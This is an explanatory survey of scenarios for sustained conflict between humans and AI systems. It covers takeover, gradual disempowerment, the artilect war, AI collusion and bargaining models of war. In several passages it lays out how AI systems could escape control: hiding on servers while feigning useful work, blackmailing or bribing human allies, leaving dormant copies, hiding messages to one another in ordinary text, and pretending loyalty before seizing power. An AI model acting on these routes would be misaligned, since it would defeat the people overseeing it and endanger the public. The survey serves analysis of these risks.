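# Scenarios of lasting conflict between human coalitions and communities of AI systems

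## What these scenarios describe and how to compare them

Scenarios of conflict between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) describe futures in which groups of people and groups of AI systems compete or fight over power, resources or survival. They can be philosophical arguments, formal models borrowed from the study of war, short narratives, sets of contrasting futures for officials, or tabletop exercises. In tabletop exercises, such as Robot Insurgency, participants play decision-makers and discuss how to respond to a written crisis. Most scenarios end quickly, either because AI systems win before people can organise or because people contain them. A few allow for sustained conflict, meaning hostile competition or fighting that lasts because neither side wins quickly and no settlement holds.

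### The parties

How long a conflict could last depends heavily on how capable the AI side is. Two sources define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently, and neither sets a precise threshold. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), a report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, uses the term roughly for systems that match or exceed human proficiency in most or all relevant cognitive capabilities. It describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as vastly exceeding human proficiency, perhaps enough to outthink all humans combined. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human labour across a wide range of the economy.

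A misaligned AI system has goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives the example of a system with the task of fixing climate change that designs a virus to decimate the human population, because its instructions didn't make clear what counts as harm. A rogue AI system acts outside the control of any human or organisation. A system can have one of these properties without the other. For example, a misaligned system may still run on its developer's servers, where the developer can shut it down. Bengio's own term, "potentially rogue AI", covers any autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humans, including one that somebody builds for that purpose and that may therefore be doing what its maker asked.

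A human coalition consists of states, firms or other human groups acting together against a group of AI systems. It may use AI systems of its own. For example, six governments and two cloud companies might agree to find and delete a set of AI agents that rents servers under false names, and use their own AI systems to search for it.

An AI-only community is a group of AI systems that coordinate and get their own resources without human members or masters. In the same invented world, it might be four thousand copies of a coding model that pay for their servers with freelance programming and warn one another which hosting companies check identities. Their human customers are not members of the community, because they only buy its services and think they have hired a person.

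In a mixed community, AI systems and humans pursue shared aims, regardless of who leads. For example, a shipping firm might let AI systems plan its investments, while human staff sign the contracts, guard the server hall and campaign for legal recognition of the systems. If the government orders a shutdown and the staff refuse, some of the human coalition's opponents are human.

Goldstein allows for many kinds of AI party, including a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents, and a union, corporation or government of different systems. He argues that a party's structure matters less than its strategic situation. That is a reasonable assumption for his question of whether war breaks out, but a less safe one for how a war continues. A party without human members has to buy or steal the services they could provide, such as owning property, voting and repairing a generator,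 or build robots to do them.

### Neighbouring scenarios

In a sudden AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over humanity in one fast move, often after a period of pretending to cooperate. There is little fighting because organised opposition has no time to form. But a takeover attempt that only partly succeeds could well start a sustained conflict.

A war between states that both use AI can still have human parties, even if it looks like a war between machines. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), a collection of short stories about how AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone, includes an example. Governments program their "red lines" directly into fleets of tens of millions of drones. One border violation sets off an automatic counterattack, which crosses one of the other side's more serious red lines, and leaders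 who want to de-escalate look weak to their voters. The drones have no cause of their own, so the war is still between the states. It becomes hard to classify only near the end of the story, when the humans are dying out and their machines continue the war without them.

Obedient AI could also help a few people seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) covers three ways advanced AI would make this easier: leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, and a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself. If other humans resist, the result is a civil war among humans in which one faction uses AI as a tool. The paper also allows for coup leaders who rely on deceptively misaligned systems, which only pretend to be loyal and later take power from them. A scenario can therefore begin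 as a coup and turn into a conflict with AI.

Humans could also lose without a fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people in order to run. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has taken around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI systems come to do most work better or more cheaply, that need disappears, and deliberate steering weakens with it. Firms that keep humans in charge lose out to competitors that hand control to AI. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies use their growing wealth to push policy and public opinion towards replacing more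 people with AI. None of this requires any AI system to seek power or coordinate with another.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth, through capital ownership or a basic income, but lose their say over the economy's direction. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

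Gradual disempowerment differs from a conflict because it has no opponent. Gruetzemacher (2026) draws the same distinction in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, classifying gradual disempowerment as accidental loss of control and a power-seeking AI system as adversarial loss of control. Accidental dynamics stop once someone breaks the links that sustain them, whereas an adversary adapts to whatever people try. Still, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that the slow and violent scenarios both assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI. Organised human resistance could interrupt that progress, but it would have to come early. In Critch and Tsimerman's version of a slow decline, some people revolt only after machines dominate the economy and the electorate, and the machines kill them quickly.

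### Drivers, triggers and forecasts

A driver is a lasting condition that a scenario assumes makes conflict likely, such as clashing goals or a fast shift in power. A trigger is the particular event that starts the conflict. Critch and Tsimerman's story of robotics companies at war with governments illustrates the difference, although both sides are human institutions. The drivers are that the companies have learned to mine, manufacture and defend themselves without outside help, that governments feel threatened, and that employees are growing more loyal to their employer than to their country. The trigger comes when a foreign state's spy drones enter one company's site, and the company destroys them and then strikes back abroad without authorisation.

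One way to test a scenario is to remove the trigger and ask whether conflict still looks likely. In the robotics story it does, since some other quarrel would probably have started it. If conflict no longer looks likely, the scenario relies on an accident and lacks an underlying cause. Unlike a story, Goldstein's paper deals almost entirely with structural causes, such as relative power and the incentives it creates, on the grounds that nobody can say much now about the motives of particular future leaders. Such an analysis can make war look likely without showing what would set it off.

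Scenarios also differ from forecasts in that they describe what would follow if something happened, not how likely it is. Cass-Beggs and da Mota are unusually open about this. They chose extreme futures because these are harder to handle and planners neglect them, and they included futures in which humans control an ASI even though they call such control highly unlikely. They add that governments would have to plan even if the chance of AGI or ASI within five years were only five per cent, a figure they use as a hypothetical rather than an estimate.

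Goldstein cites an actual forecast, a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a probability of at least 10% to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That figure covers every route to such an outcome, fast or slow, with or without a war, so it doesn't give the probability of a long conflict. Adding events to a scenario also makes it easier to believe, even though each one can only make it less probable.

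### Six questions for comparing scenarios

Scenarios from such different sources can be compared by asking the same questions about each. The answers below come from Critch and Tsimerman's story of two AGI systems, one of the few published cases of a mixed community at war.

1. Who is on each side? Two AGI systems and a minority of humanity, more than a few per cent but less than half, fight the humans who reject AGI rule.
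2. What drives the conflict? A social media AI, through training that imitates human behaviour, has acquired something like a desire to survive, and humans can switch it off.
3. What triggers it? The two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots.
4. What do humans do for the AI side? An employee of an AGI company, bribed and afraid to refuse, copies out the source code of an AGI system. Later, human supporters accept the two systems as their government and go to war on their side.
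5. How long does it last, and why? Critch and Tsimerman give no duration, and no reason for the war to drag on.
6. How does it end? The AI side wins and keeps the survivors comfortable, then builds an economy that runs without people and exterminates them.

### The condition for a long conflict

To answer the fifth question, a scenario needs an AI side that is strong enough to survive but too weak, or too dependent on humans, to win immediately. Goldstein sets similar limits by confining his analysis to a wide "middle" of AI power. He leaves out systems much weaker than humans because they would pose little risk, and dramatically stronger ones because they would need almost no strategy. The wider the gap in power, the less a conflict would harm the stronger side.

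Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure on which an advanced AI system depends: data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. It needs all five to function at global scale, but some of them may be enough for it to survive in one place or region. So an AI side could lose most of the world's networks and still exist. It might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, or restart when people relax their containment measures. People would have strong reasons to relax them, because the most severe measures include shutting down power grids, which would disrupt hospitals and supply chains. This suggests a fairly concrete way for a long conflict to arise, in which a coalition cannot keep the power off for ever and its opponent only has to wait, although Gruetzemacher is writing about emergency response and not about war. He takes his definition of loss of control from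 Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A long conflict would be one of the extremely costly cases.

Dependence is the less secure half of the condition. An AI side that needs people to run power stations has a reason to keep those people alive and willing to work. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that such a partnership is unstable when capabilities are unequal, though it also sets out the hopeful view that AI will go on depending on what humans supply, which would leave humans with bargaining power. In Cass-Beggs and da Mota's scenario, the rogue ASI enlists humans only until it can act without them. The main question is how long an AI side would take to replace human help, which depends at least as much on robots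 and factories as on intelligence.

AI systems could also pass through the middle range very quickly. Cass-Beggs and da Mota leave AGI out of their selected scenarios because they regard it as a transitory state. They argue that once one human-level system exists, many copies can run at higher speed, and ASI follows immediately or soon after. This argument applies better to a developer with full data centres than to a hunted group of agents on rented servers, which might have a human-level model but lack the computing power to improve it.

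The right balance of strength does not always lead to war. Goldstein points out that most conflicts do not become wars, because fighting destroys resources that the two sides could have divided. A long conflict therefore also requires some reason why bargains fail.

Little has been published on this middle case. Goldstein called his 2025 paper the first careful analysis of whether AI and humanity will go to war, and a year later Gruetzemacher still found very little on what to do once an AI system operates outside human control. This is probably partly because the early literature, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts, treated loss of control mainly as a threshold, with a system either under human control or not. Newer work recognises intermediate and chronic forms. The safety organisation Apollo Research, for instance, has a middle band for severe damage that is difficult but not impossible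 to contain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it, which is roughly what people in a stalemate would experience. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, however, assume in a footnote that a world with both controlled and rogue ASIs would be unstable and would "eventually" tip one way or the other. They do not say how long that would take, so their assumption allows for a conflict of many years.

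## Arguments about who would be on each side

How long a conflict lasts depends partly on who fights whom. Writers on the subject have described three possible divisions: humans who want to build superintelligent machines against humans who want to stop them, AI systems as a group against people as a group, and rival coalitions that each contain both people and AI systems. A human coalition may hold out for a long time if it can still trust some capable AI systems, but it probably can't if all its own systems turn on it.

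### Humans against humans

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis first predicted a war among humans in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in 1989 and published in 1990. He expanded the idea in a long draft in 2001 and a book, *The Artilect War*, in 2005. His 2008 paper, also titled *The Artilect War*, summarizes the book and gives the most compact version of the argument. "Artilect" is his word for an artificial intellect far above the human level. He thinks the question of whether to build artilects will dominate world politics this century, much as the question of who should own capital dominated it in the nineteenth and twentieth.

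De Garis bases his case that such machines are possible mostly on hardware calculations. He puts the brain's processing rate at about 10¹⁶ bits per second, from 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, every connection signalling at up to 10 bits per second. A hand-held device that stored one bit on each atom and switched it in a femtosecond would reach 10⁴⁰ bits per second, 10²⁴ times the brain's rate. He expected storage at one bit per atom by about 2020, which did not happen. Fast switching is also not the same as intelligence, and he concedes that neuroscience would have to supply the design. But his political argument depends only on machines being able to defeat humanity, so it still holds if his numbers are far too high.

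De Garis expects people to split into camps over whether to build artilects, his term for machines far more intelligent than humans. Cosmists want to build them. Some hold this almost as a religious belief and see humanity as a step towards a higher form of being. Other Cosmist motives are commercial and military. De Garis expects the AI and robot industries to be too large to stop, and he thinks neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry can risk letting the other get ahead. Terrans, named after the Latin word for earth, oppose the project because artilects might come to regard humans as pests and exterminate them. A builder's good intentions would not reassure them, because de Garis thinks engineers will have to evolve artilects instead of designing them, which would make the machines' behaviour unpredictable.

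The third camp, the Cyborgs (called "Cyborgists" in Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*), want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. In Vice's interview *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, de Garis imagines parents adding a grain of engineered sand to a newborn's brain, with vastly more computing power than the brain, after which the baby is no longer human. Some Cyborgists hope that merging with machines would end the dispute, since everybody could become an artilect. De Garis expects that the sight of cyborgs in daily life would instead bring the war closer, because to a Terran an advanced cyborg and an artilect are nearly the same thing.

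Terrans fear that artilects could easily defeat humans, in which case Terrans can win only by fighting before anyone builds one. De Garis expects political parties to form first, followed by assassinations of company heads and sabotage of robot factories. In his scenario, the Terrans then take over a world government, which he thinks is likely to exist by mid-century, and start killing millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs, which they justify as necessary to save billions. But Cosmists can anticipate this reasoning, so they arm in advance and strike back at once.

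The argument is a case for preventive war, and it assumes that Terrans will know when they are about to lose their chance to act. AI has so far improved gradually over many releases, and people disagree about which release, if any, marks the point after which it would be too late. The argument also leaves out a less violent option. Terrans who controlled a world government could close chip factories and inspect data centres, which would kill far fewer people than a purge and be easier to defend to undecided people.

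#### The extrapolation to billions of deaths

De Garis estimates his death toll, which he calls "gigadeath", by extending a graph of deaths in major wars. He gives 1 million dead for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50–100 million for the Second. If the curve continues, he says, a major war in the late twenty-first century would kill billions.

The graph has only three data points. An exponential curve drawn from 1 million in 1815 through his range for 1945 gives between 4 and 17 billion deaths by 2090, and the upper figure is well above most projections of world population for that year. The result also depends heavily on which wars are chosen. The Taiping Rebellion in China ended in 1864 and killed at least 20 million people by common estimates. If the curve starts there, it gives between about 260 million and 1.8 billion deaths. The graph also leaves out the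 decades since 1945, when no war has been as deadly as the Second World War. His totals for political deaths in the twentieth century vary too, from about 300 million in the 2008 paper to about 200 million in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website.

Such a war could still be large. Weapons that could kill hundreds of millions already exist, and people who believe their species is at stake might use them. But this argument is based on weapons and motives, and the graph provides no evidence for it.

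#### Would the camps hold together?

De Garis's evidence that the camps would be evenly matched comes from his own lectures. He asks the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out, and the vote usually falls between 40/60 and 60/40. People who attend a talk on the subject are not a representative sample of the public, and a show of hands is weak evidence of who would kill for their answer. De Garis takes the even split as a sign of bitterness to come, but he also reports that most people in the room, himself included, feel torn. The split could at least as easily mean that many people belong to neither camp and would accept a compromise, such as slower development.

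The camps would be most stable if everyone agreed that the decision was irreversible and had to be made soon. Loyalty to country would divide members of the same camp. De Garis expects Cosmism to gain support in rival defence ministries, but an American Cosmist and a Chinese Cosmist would then be building artilects to use against each other. Terrans would have to choose between fighting a technologically advanced enemy without the most advanced technology and building some of it themselves, and that choice would probably divide them.

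The two sides could also avoid conflict by separating. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), an early reply to a magazine interview with de Garis, the cryptographer Hal Finney describes a future in which Cosmists leave an Earth that Terrans dominate. He recalls the roboticist Hans Moravec suggesting that this would bring temporary stability, with the AIs in space leaving Earth alone for some time. The stability would be only temporary because Terrans fear artilects that grow more powerful in space.

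No AI system is a party to de Garis's war, since the Terrans attack to prevent artilects from existing. If the Cosmists finished an artilect during the fighting, they would belong to a mixed community, but by his assumptions the war would soon be over. A long conflict fits his premises better if the Terrans win, because they would have to keep searching for secret projects for as long as anybody knew how to build an artilect.

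### AI systems as one bloc

In his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a conflict between AI systems and humans. He asks readers to suppose that, for some reason, humans consistently build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then asks who would win. He leaves the question of why the systems would want to do this for later essays.

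An older answer relied on superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a system with "cognitive superpowers" that could improve itself, hack software worldwide, manipulate people and invent decisive weapons. Karnofsky finds this plausible but doesn't think the argument needs it. He assumes a system that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and argues that large numbers of such systems would be enough.

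#### How many copies

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one can then run many copies on the same machines. Karnofsky takes his estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing power needed for transformative AI through comparisons with the brain. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. If training lasted a year, the same hardware could run about 300 million copies at once. If it lasted four months, the hardware could run more than 900 million.

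Three hundred million copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion, and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. Each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware, and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly lead to billions of copies. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could take over the world*, he considers tens or hundreds of billions, at which point machines would do most of the world's thinking.

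One reader of the essay proposed a simple rule that the money spent training a language model would pay for about as much output as there was text in the training data. Suppose the data came to 30 trillion words and a person thinks at ten words per second. The training budget would then pay for only about 100,000 years of thought, roughly three thousand times less than Karnofsky's figure. His figure is higher because he assumes a training run far larger than a model with that running cost would need to process a fixed stock of text once.

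Developers, however, own far more hardware than one such training run would use. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) start from this hardware and compare the number of tokens (fragments of words) that AI systems process in a day with the number a human worker gets through while reading, thinking and writing. They give a figure of tens of millions of digital workers at OpenAI in the abstract, and also explain a figure of 7 million in the article, which is from the research institute Epoch AI. These workers are far more limited than Karnofsky's copies because they could do only a narrow set of tasks.

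AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. That equals the thinking time of 50 million people. If the company used all its computing power this way, the figure would be about 800 million, which is the same order of magnitude as Karnofsky's number. This is a scenario's forecast, but measured capacity is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A population of hundreds of millions seems plausible, though it may arrive some time after the first human-level system.

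#### From numbers to victory

Karnofsky next explains how the copies could get a safe place to run, since people could still switch off their servers. He calls such a place an "AI headquarters", meaning property where AI systems can operate servers and factories without interference. The copies could recruit human allies with money, blackmail or a promise of better treatment after the takeover, and have those allies rent the buildings. They could also stay on a company's servers and pretend to do useful work. If they already operated military drones, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government. The AI systems at a headquarters could then pay for its growth and make weapons, until AI systems elsewhere joined them in an attack.

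In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems would mostly behave well until they saw a chance of winning together. He compares them to a population before a revolution, which avoids hopeless local uprisings. He thinks slow and cautious deployment would not remove the danger. If people restricted human-level AI to a small part of the world's computing power, a single escaped system could copy itself onto the rest, which he calls "dry tinder", a phrase he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman.

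The headquarters stage looks more like a sustained conflict than anything else in the essay. Karnofsky imagines a site with enough weapons and human allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The AI systems there would clearly be seeking autonomy and breaking some rules, but the full extent of the threat would be unclear. He treats this stage as a step toward an AI victory, but it could last for years if the headquarters grew slowly or the surrounding states kept some reliable AI systems of their own.

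The assumption that AI systems would act as a bloc matters most here. Karnofsky twice adds that the AIs are more likely to succeed if the systems humans were trying to use for help are also coordinating against humans. Otherwise, governments might have hundreds of millions of AI workers guarding networks and searching for hidden servers, and the AIs at a headquarters would face opponents that could think as fast as they do.

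#### Why copies might cooperate

Readers objected that many companies and governments will have AI systems, and that systems with different goals should compete with one another as well as with people. Karnofsky answers in the essay that a balance of power between companies or states gives no protection if their AI systems have goals unlike human ones and will work together. "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans," he writes. This assumes that the AI systems will work together, which is what the objection questions. He was more tentative in his reply to readers, where he saw no clear answer to whether AI systems would share many goals or find it easier to coordinate with one another than with people. He thought each was reasonably likely if developers built all the systems by very similar methods.

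Copies of one model have the best reasons to cooperate. If the model's goal is some state of the world, such as a particular theorem being proved or a particular company being rich, every copy shares that goal and it doesn't matter which copy achieves it. But if the goal is to keep itself running, each copy has a different goal, and two copies that need the same server are rivals. Copies could also become less alike after months of different work and memories.

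AI systems can act alike without cooperating. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that identical agents can all fail on the same unusual case, and that an observer can easily mistake this for genuine agreement. A human coalition that saw thousands of copies misbehave at once could therefore wrongly infer a conspiracy. It could also exploit the sameness, because an input that misleads one copy would probably mislead the rest.

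### Would AI systems with different goals combine?

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that misaligned AI systems from different developers would combine even if they all had different goals. He starts with the more exotic arguments. Very capable reasoners might think so similarly that each could predict the others and rely on a bargain they never discussed. They might agree to build a successor system whose goals are a weighted mixture of theirs and hand their resources to it. They might also hide messages to one another in ordinary text. In each case humans can't join the deal, because they can't follow the reasoning or check the code.

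His main argument does not depend on this. Powerful groups that hate one another often cooperate to exploit a weaker one, and Ruthenis thinks this is because they communicate faster and better with one another than with their victims. He imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other by making one of them a good offer. Before the tribe's next meeting, the two powers have talked many times. The power that received the offer has hinted at it to score a point against its rival, and the rival has grown suspicious. Eventually the rival makes a better counter-offer than the tribe ever could, and the two powers divide the territory between them.

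A commenter on Ruthenis's post replied that colonial history went differently. European powers fought one another for territory, and local peoples took sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the commenter thinks the choice of ally probably mattered. Ruthenis asked in response how often the colonised ended up better off. Both can be right, because divisions among the strong can prolong a conflict and improve the terms for the weak without saving them in the end.

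In the discussion of the economist Robin Hanson's *Why not wait on AI risk*, one participant makes another argument for a bloc: every coalition needs an obvious boundary. If all the AI systems but one joined with humans to destroy the remaining one, the members would have to wonder which of them would be next. They would have less reason to worry in a coalition of all the AIs against the humans, because humans differ from every AI system.

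The weakest AI system would still have reason to fear the others once the humans were gone. People leave the wealth of the very old alone for a similar reason, since a society that robs one group may later rob another. AI systems could also take sides by developer, by owner or by who pays for their servers, because those boundaries are visible too. A split between AI systems and people is most natural if people treat all AI systems as one enemy, for instance by trying to delete every advanced model after one of them attacks.

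Trust is the main point of disagreement. If two AI systems can inspect each other's code or verify each other's promises, human overseers may be able to use the same methods. If they plot by email, an investigator can pose as an AI system and ask about the plan. Critics of Karnofsky's essay therefore doubted that AI systems could coordinate easily while remaining hard to oversee. That could still happen if verification required superhuman ability, as Ruthenis assumes, so his argument is strongest for superintelligent systems and fairly weak for the roughly human-level ones in Karnofsky's essay.

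The design of AI systems also affects how easily they could conspire. A second commenter on Ruthenis's post described systems that receive a single request, answer it and lose all memory of it. Such a system has no information about who is asking or whether anyone is watching, so it has little opportunity to negotiate a conspiracy. Agents that work for days with memory and open communication have much more opportunity to do so.

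### AI systems on every side

Some critics reject the idea of "AI against humanity". One reply to Karnofsky argues that a general strike of AI workers is unlikely because companies will use their own AI systems to watch the systems they employ. Individual AI systems, corporations, states and people would all hold power and pursue different ends. If fighting broke out, the parties would probably be coalitions drawn from all of these.

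Andrew Critch, whose later stories with Tsimerman include wars among AI-run institutions, gives the most detailed account of how such coalitions could form. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes futures with many powerful AI-enabled actors, in which no single one causes the disaster. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and the group keeps going if one of them wanders off.

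The main story is about a "production web". Companies buy software that manages staff better than managers do, and those that refuse fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, manufacturing and utilities increasingly trade with one another, until they can operate without anyone outside the web. Their products are cheap and plentiful, but their real objectives are opaque. Eventually the companies use up farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't. Critch also tells a version in which engineering is automated before management, and another in which banks automate to keep up. All three versions end the same way because the pressure to compete drives each of them.

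The version with automated banks contains the clearest account of a mixed community. Countries with loose rules attract production-web companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean "civil war against the production web companies and the people depending on them", and no shutdown follows. The AI side has human supporters because people live on what the companies produce, and an attack on the companies would threaten their food supply. These supporters need not believe in AI rule or like machines.

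A faster version involves decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), here software agents that make deals and hold digital money. One DAO builds free houses, at first 10,000 a day and by the end of the first year 100,000 a day, and gives homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation. Religious leaders call the new economy a miracle. Later, three DAOs whose factories build more factories agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors, an arrangement that leaves humans out, but each fortifies its own sector in preparation for war with the others. AI systems may therefore form a bloc at some times and not at others.

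In Critch's stories, people's dependence on the AI economy holds each side together and also keeps war from starting. That dependence would weaken if a government could supply food and power from elsewhere, or if the companies stopped trying to please people before the companies could defend themselves. In his stories, the companies' defences are ready first. One objection is that Critch assumes misalignment without saying so. On this view, a fully automated firm that faithfully served its shareholders would compete just as hard, but it would spend its gains on them and preserve the oxygen they need to live. If that is right, competition alone doesn't produce the final catastrophe, though it could still produce a conflict between people who own such firms and people who don't, with loyal AI systems on both sides.

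Critch also describes slow wars between human powers, in which each side reluctantly builds more lethal robots until hardly anyone is left. He thinks extinction may be less likely in a slow war than in a fast one, because people have more opportunities to make peace. Few other authors in the literature consider what difference a war's duration makes.

#### Could humans win AI allies?

A debate in 2025 considered whether people could break up an AI bloc by offering some of its members a better deal. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposted a critique of the AI 2027 scenario by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and a long discussion followed. Buterin had argued that defensive technology, much of it built by other AI systems, could stop a superintelligent AI from wiping out humanity cleanly. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author,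 agreed that history is usually messier than his scenario and said he could imagine a "messy war" instead of a single biological attack. He still expected humanity to lose such a war if governments had already trusted a misaligned superintelligence.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably combine and divide what they gained. Tom Davidson, another researcher, asked why they wouldn't side with a human group instead. A single defector could expose the rest. People can also make offers through courts and contracts that they have reasons to honour. AI systems plotting a coup would find it harder to trust each other's promises, because they are already planning to break the law and deceive people. Davidson compared this to revolutions that turn on their own members.

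A commenter called GideonF gave an example in which humans offer an AI system 80% of all future resources for helping to defeat two other AI systems. If it joined those systems against the humans instead, a three-way split would give it about 33%. If it thought both plans equally likely to defeat their targets, it should accept the human offer even if it considered the human promise as little as 42% as reliable as the other systems' promise. Humans might not have to offer so much, since an AI system with modest wants gains little from extra resources.

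Critics argued that the deal would be unreliable. Ruthenis argued that people can't enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, and can't check that it will keep its side because any tool it gave them for checking would contain a flaw it could exploit. Finnveden thought that even if a generous offer would prevent a takeover, there was a less than 50% chance that humans would make one. He also doubted that people could tell which AI faction was telling the truth once the arguments became too complicated for them. AI systems might arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after a takeover, so that they wouldn't need to rely on promises. Davidson conceded that superintelligent systems would eventually be better than people at pursuing useful deals, but still saw law as a human advantage.

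Whether humans would have a friendly AI system to ally with depends on how concentrated the industry is. Kokotajlo expects the leading projects to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had an aligned system, but he expects alignment work to delay a company by more than that. Davidson thought even a six-month lag might be tolerable, because a takeover and new physical defences would both take years. The AI researcher Abram Demski doubted that more companies would help much, since they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

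An alliance between people and friendly AI systems would be fairly stable as long as both faced a stronger common enemy and the people still controlled something the AI systems needed. The commenter who challenged Ruthenis's history expects partly aligned systems to gather around humanity, and misaligned ones to form a rival coalition in response. The commenter compares this to the Second World War, in which the Allies beat the Axis and the West then fell out with the Soviet Union almost immediately. By the same logic, a human coalition that won with the help of AI allies could then come into conflict with them.

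## Formal models of war and peace between humans and AI

If humans and AI systems could foresee roughly how a war between them would end, they could settle on similar terms at the start and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Political scientists have long asked why states so often fail to do this, and formal models of conflict between humans and AI are mostly based on their answers.

### The bargaining model

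The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would prefer to a risky and damaging war. In his model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and the winner of a war takes all of it. Suppose the AI side wins with probability p, and that war loses the AI side a and humans h, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth p − a to the AI side and 1 − p − h to humans. The AI side prefers any share above p − a to fighting. Humans prefer giving it any share below p + h to fighting, because they then keep more than 1 − p − h. The shares between these two limits form the bargaining range, whose width is a + h, the combined loss from war.

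Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.6, a = 0.1 and h = 0.15. Both sides then prefer any AI share between 0.5 and 0.75 to war. Neither side has to be friendly, and the split can be unfair, with most of the prize going to the side that would probably win a war.

Fearon argued that essentially two mechanisms can lead rational states to war anyway. One is that each side has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. With the same illustrative costs, suppose the AI side believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while humans put it at 0.5. The AI side demands at least 0.7 and humans offer at most 0.65, so there is no settlement that both sides prefer to war. This happens whenever the AI side's estimate of its chance exceeds the humans' estimate by more than the total cost of war (here 0.3 against 0.25). Talking may not close the gap. If the AI side's confidence comes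 from a software flaw it plans to exploit, it can't prove its strength without showing humans what to repair.

The other mechanism is a commitment problem, which can cause war even if both sides know each other's strength exactly. Suppose the prize yields 1 in every period, and each period counts for 0.9 of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. The AI side's chance of winning is 0.3 now and will be 0.8 from the next period on. War permanently lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per period.

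- If humans fight now, they expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 per period, which is worth 6 in total.
- If they keep the peace, the most they can get this period is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the AI side could get 0.7 by fighting, so it will accept no less, and humans keep at most 0.3 per period. That later stream is worth 2.7 today, so the best possible peace is worth 3.7.

Humans, as the declining side, therefore attack first. Both sides would do better with a permanent AI share of 0.3, which would give humans 7 instead of 6 and the AI side 3 instead of 2. But the AI side can't credibly promise to keep to 0.3 once it could get 0.7 by fighting.

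Larger expected losses would prevent this war. If humans expected to lose 0.33 per period instead of 0.1, fighting would be worth no more to them than the best peace. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) models rivalry between states and reaches a more general result: when a rival is rising fast enough, the declining state attacks unless the expected losses from war are large enough. It also describes a middle course in which states keep trade barriers in place, which doesn't slow the rival's rise but shrinks the resources in dispute and may therefore weaken the motive for war.

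A slower shift in power would also help prevent war. If the AI side's chance of winning rose from 0.3 to 0.8 in thirteen equal steps, the AI side could offer humans enough in every period to make waiting as good for them as fighting. It would start by leaving them about 95% of the prize. If the chance rose in a single jump, the AI side would have to give humans more than the whole prize in the first period. The speed of AI progress therefore matters at least as much as its extent.

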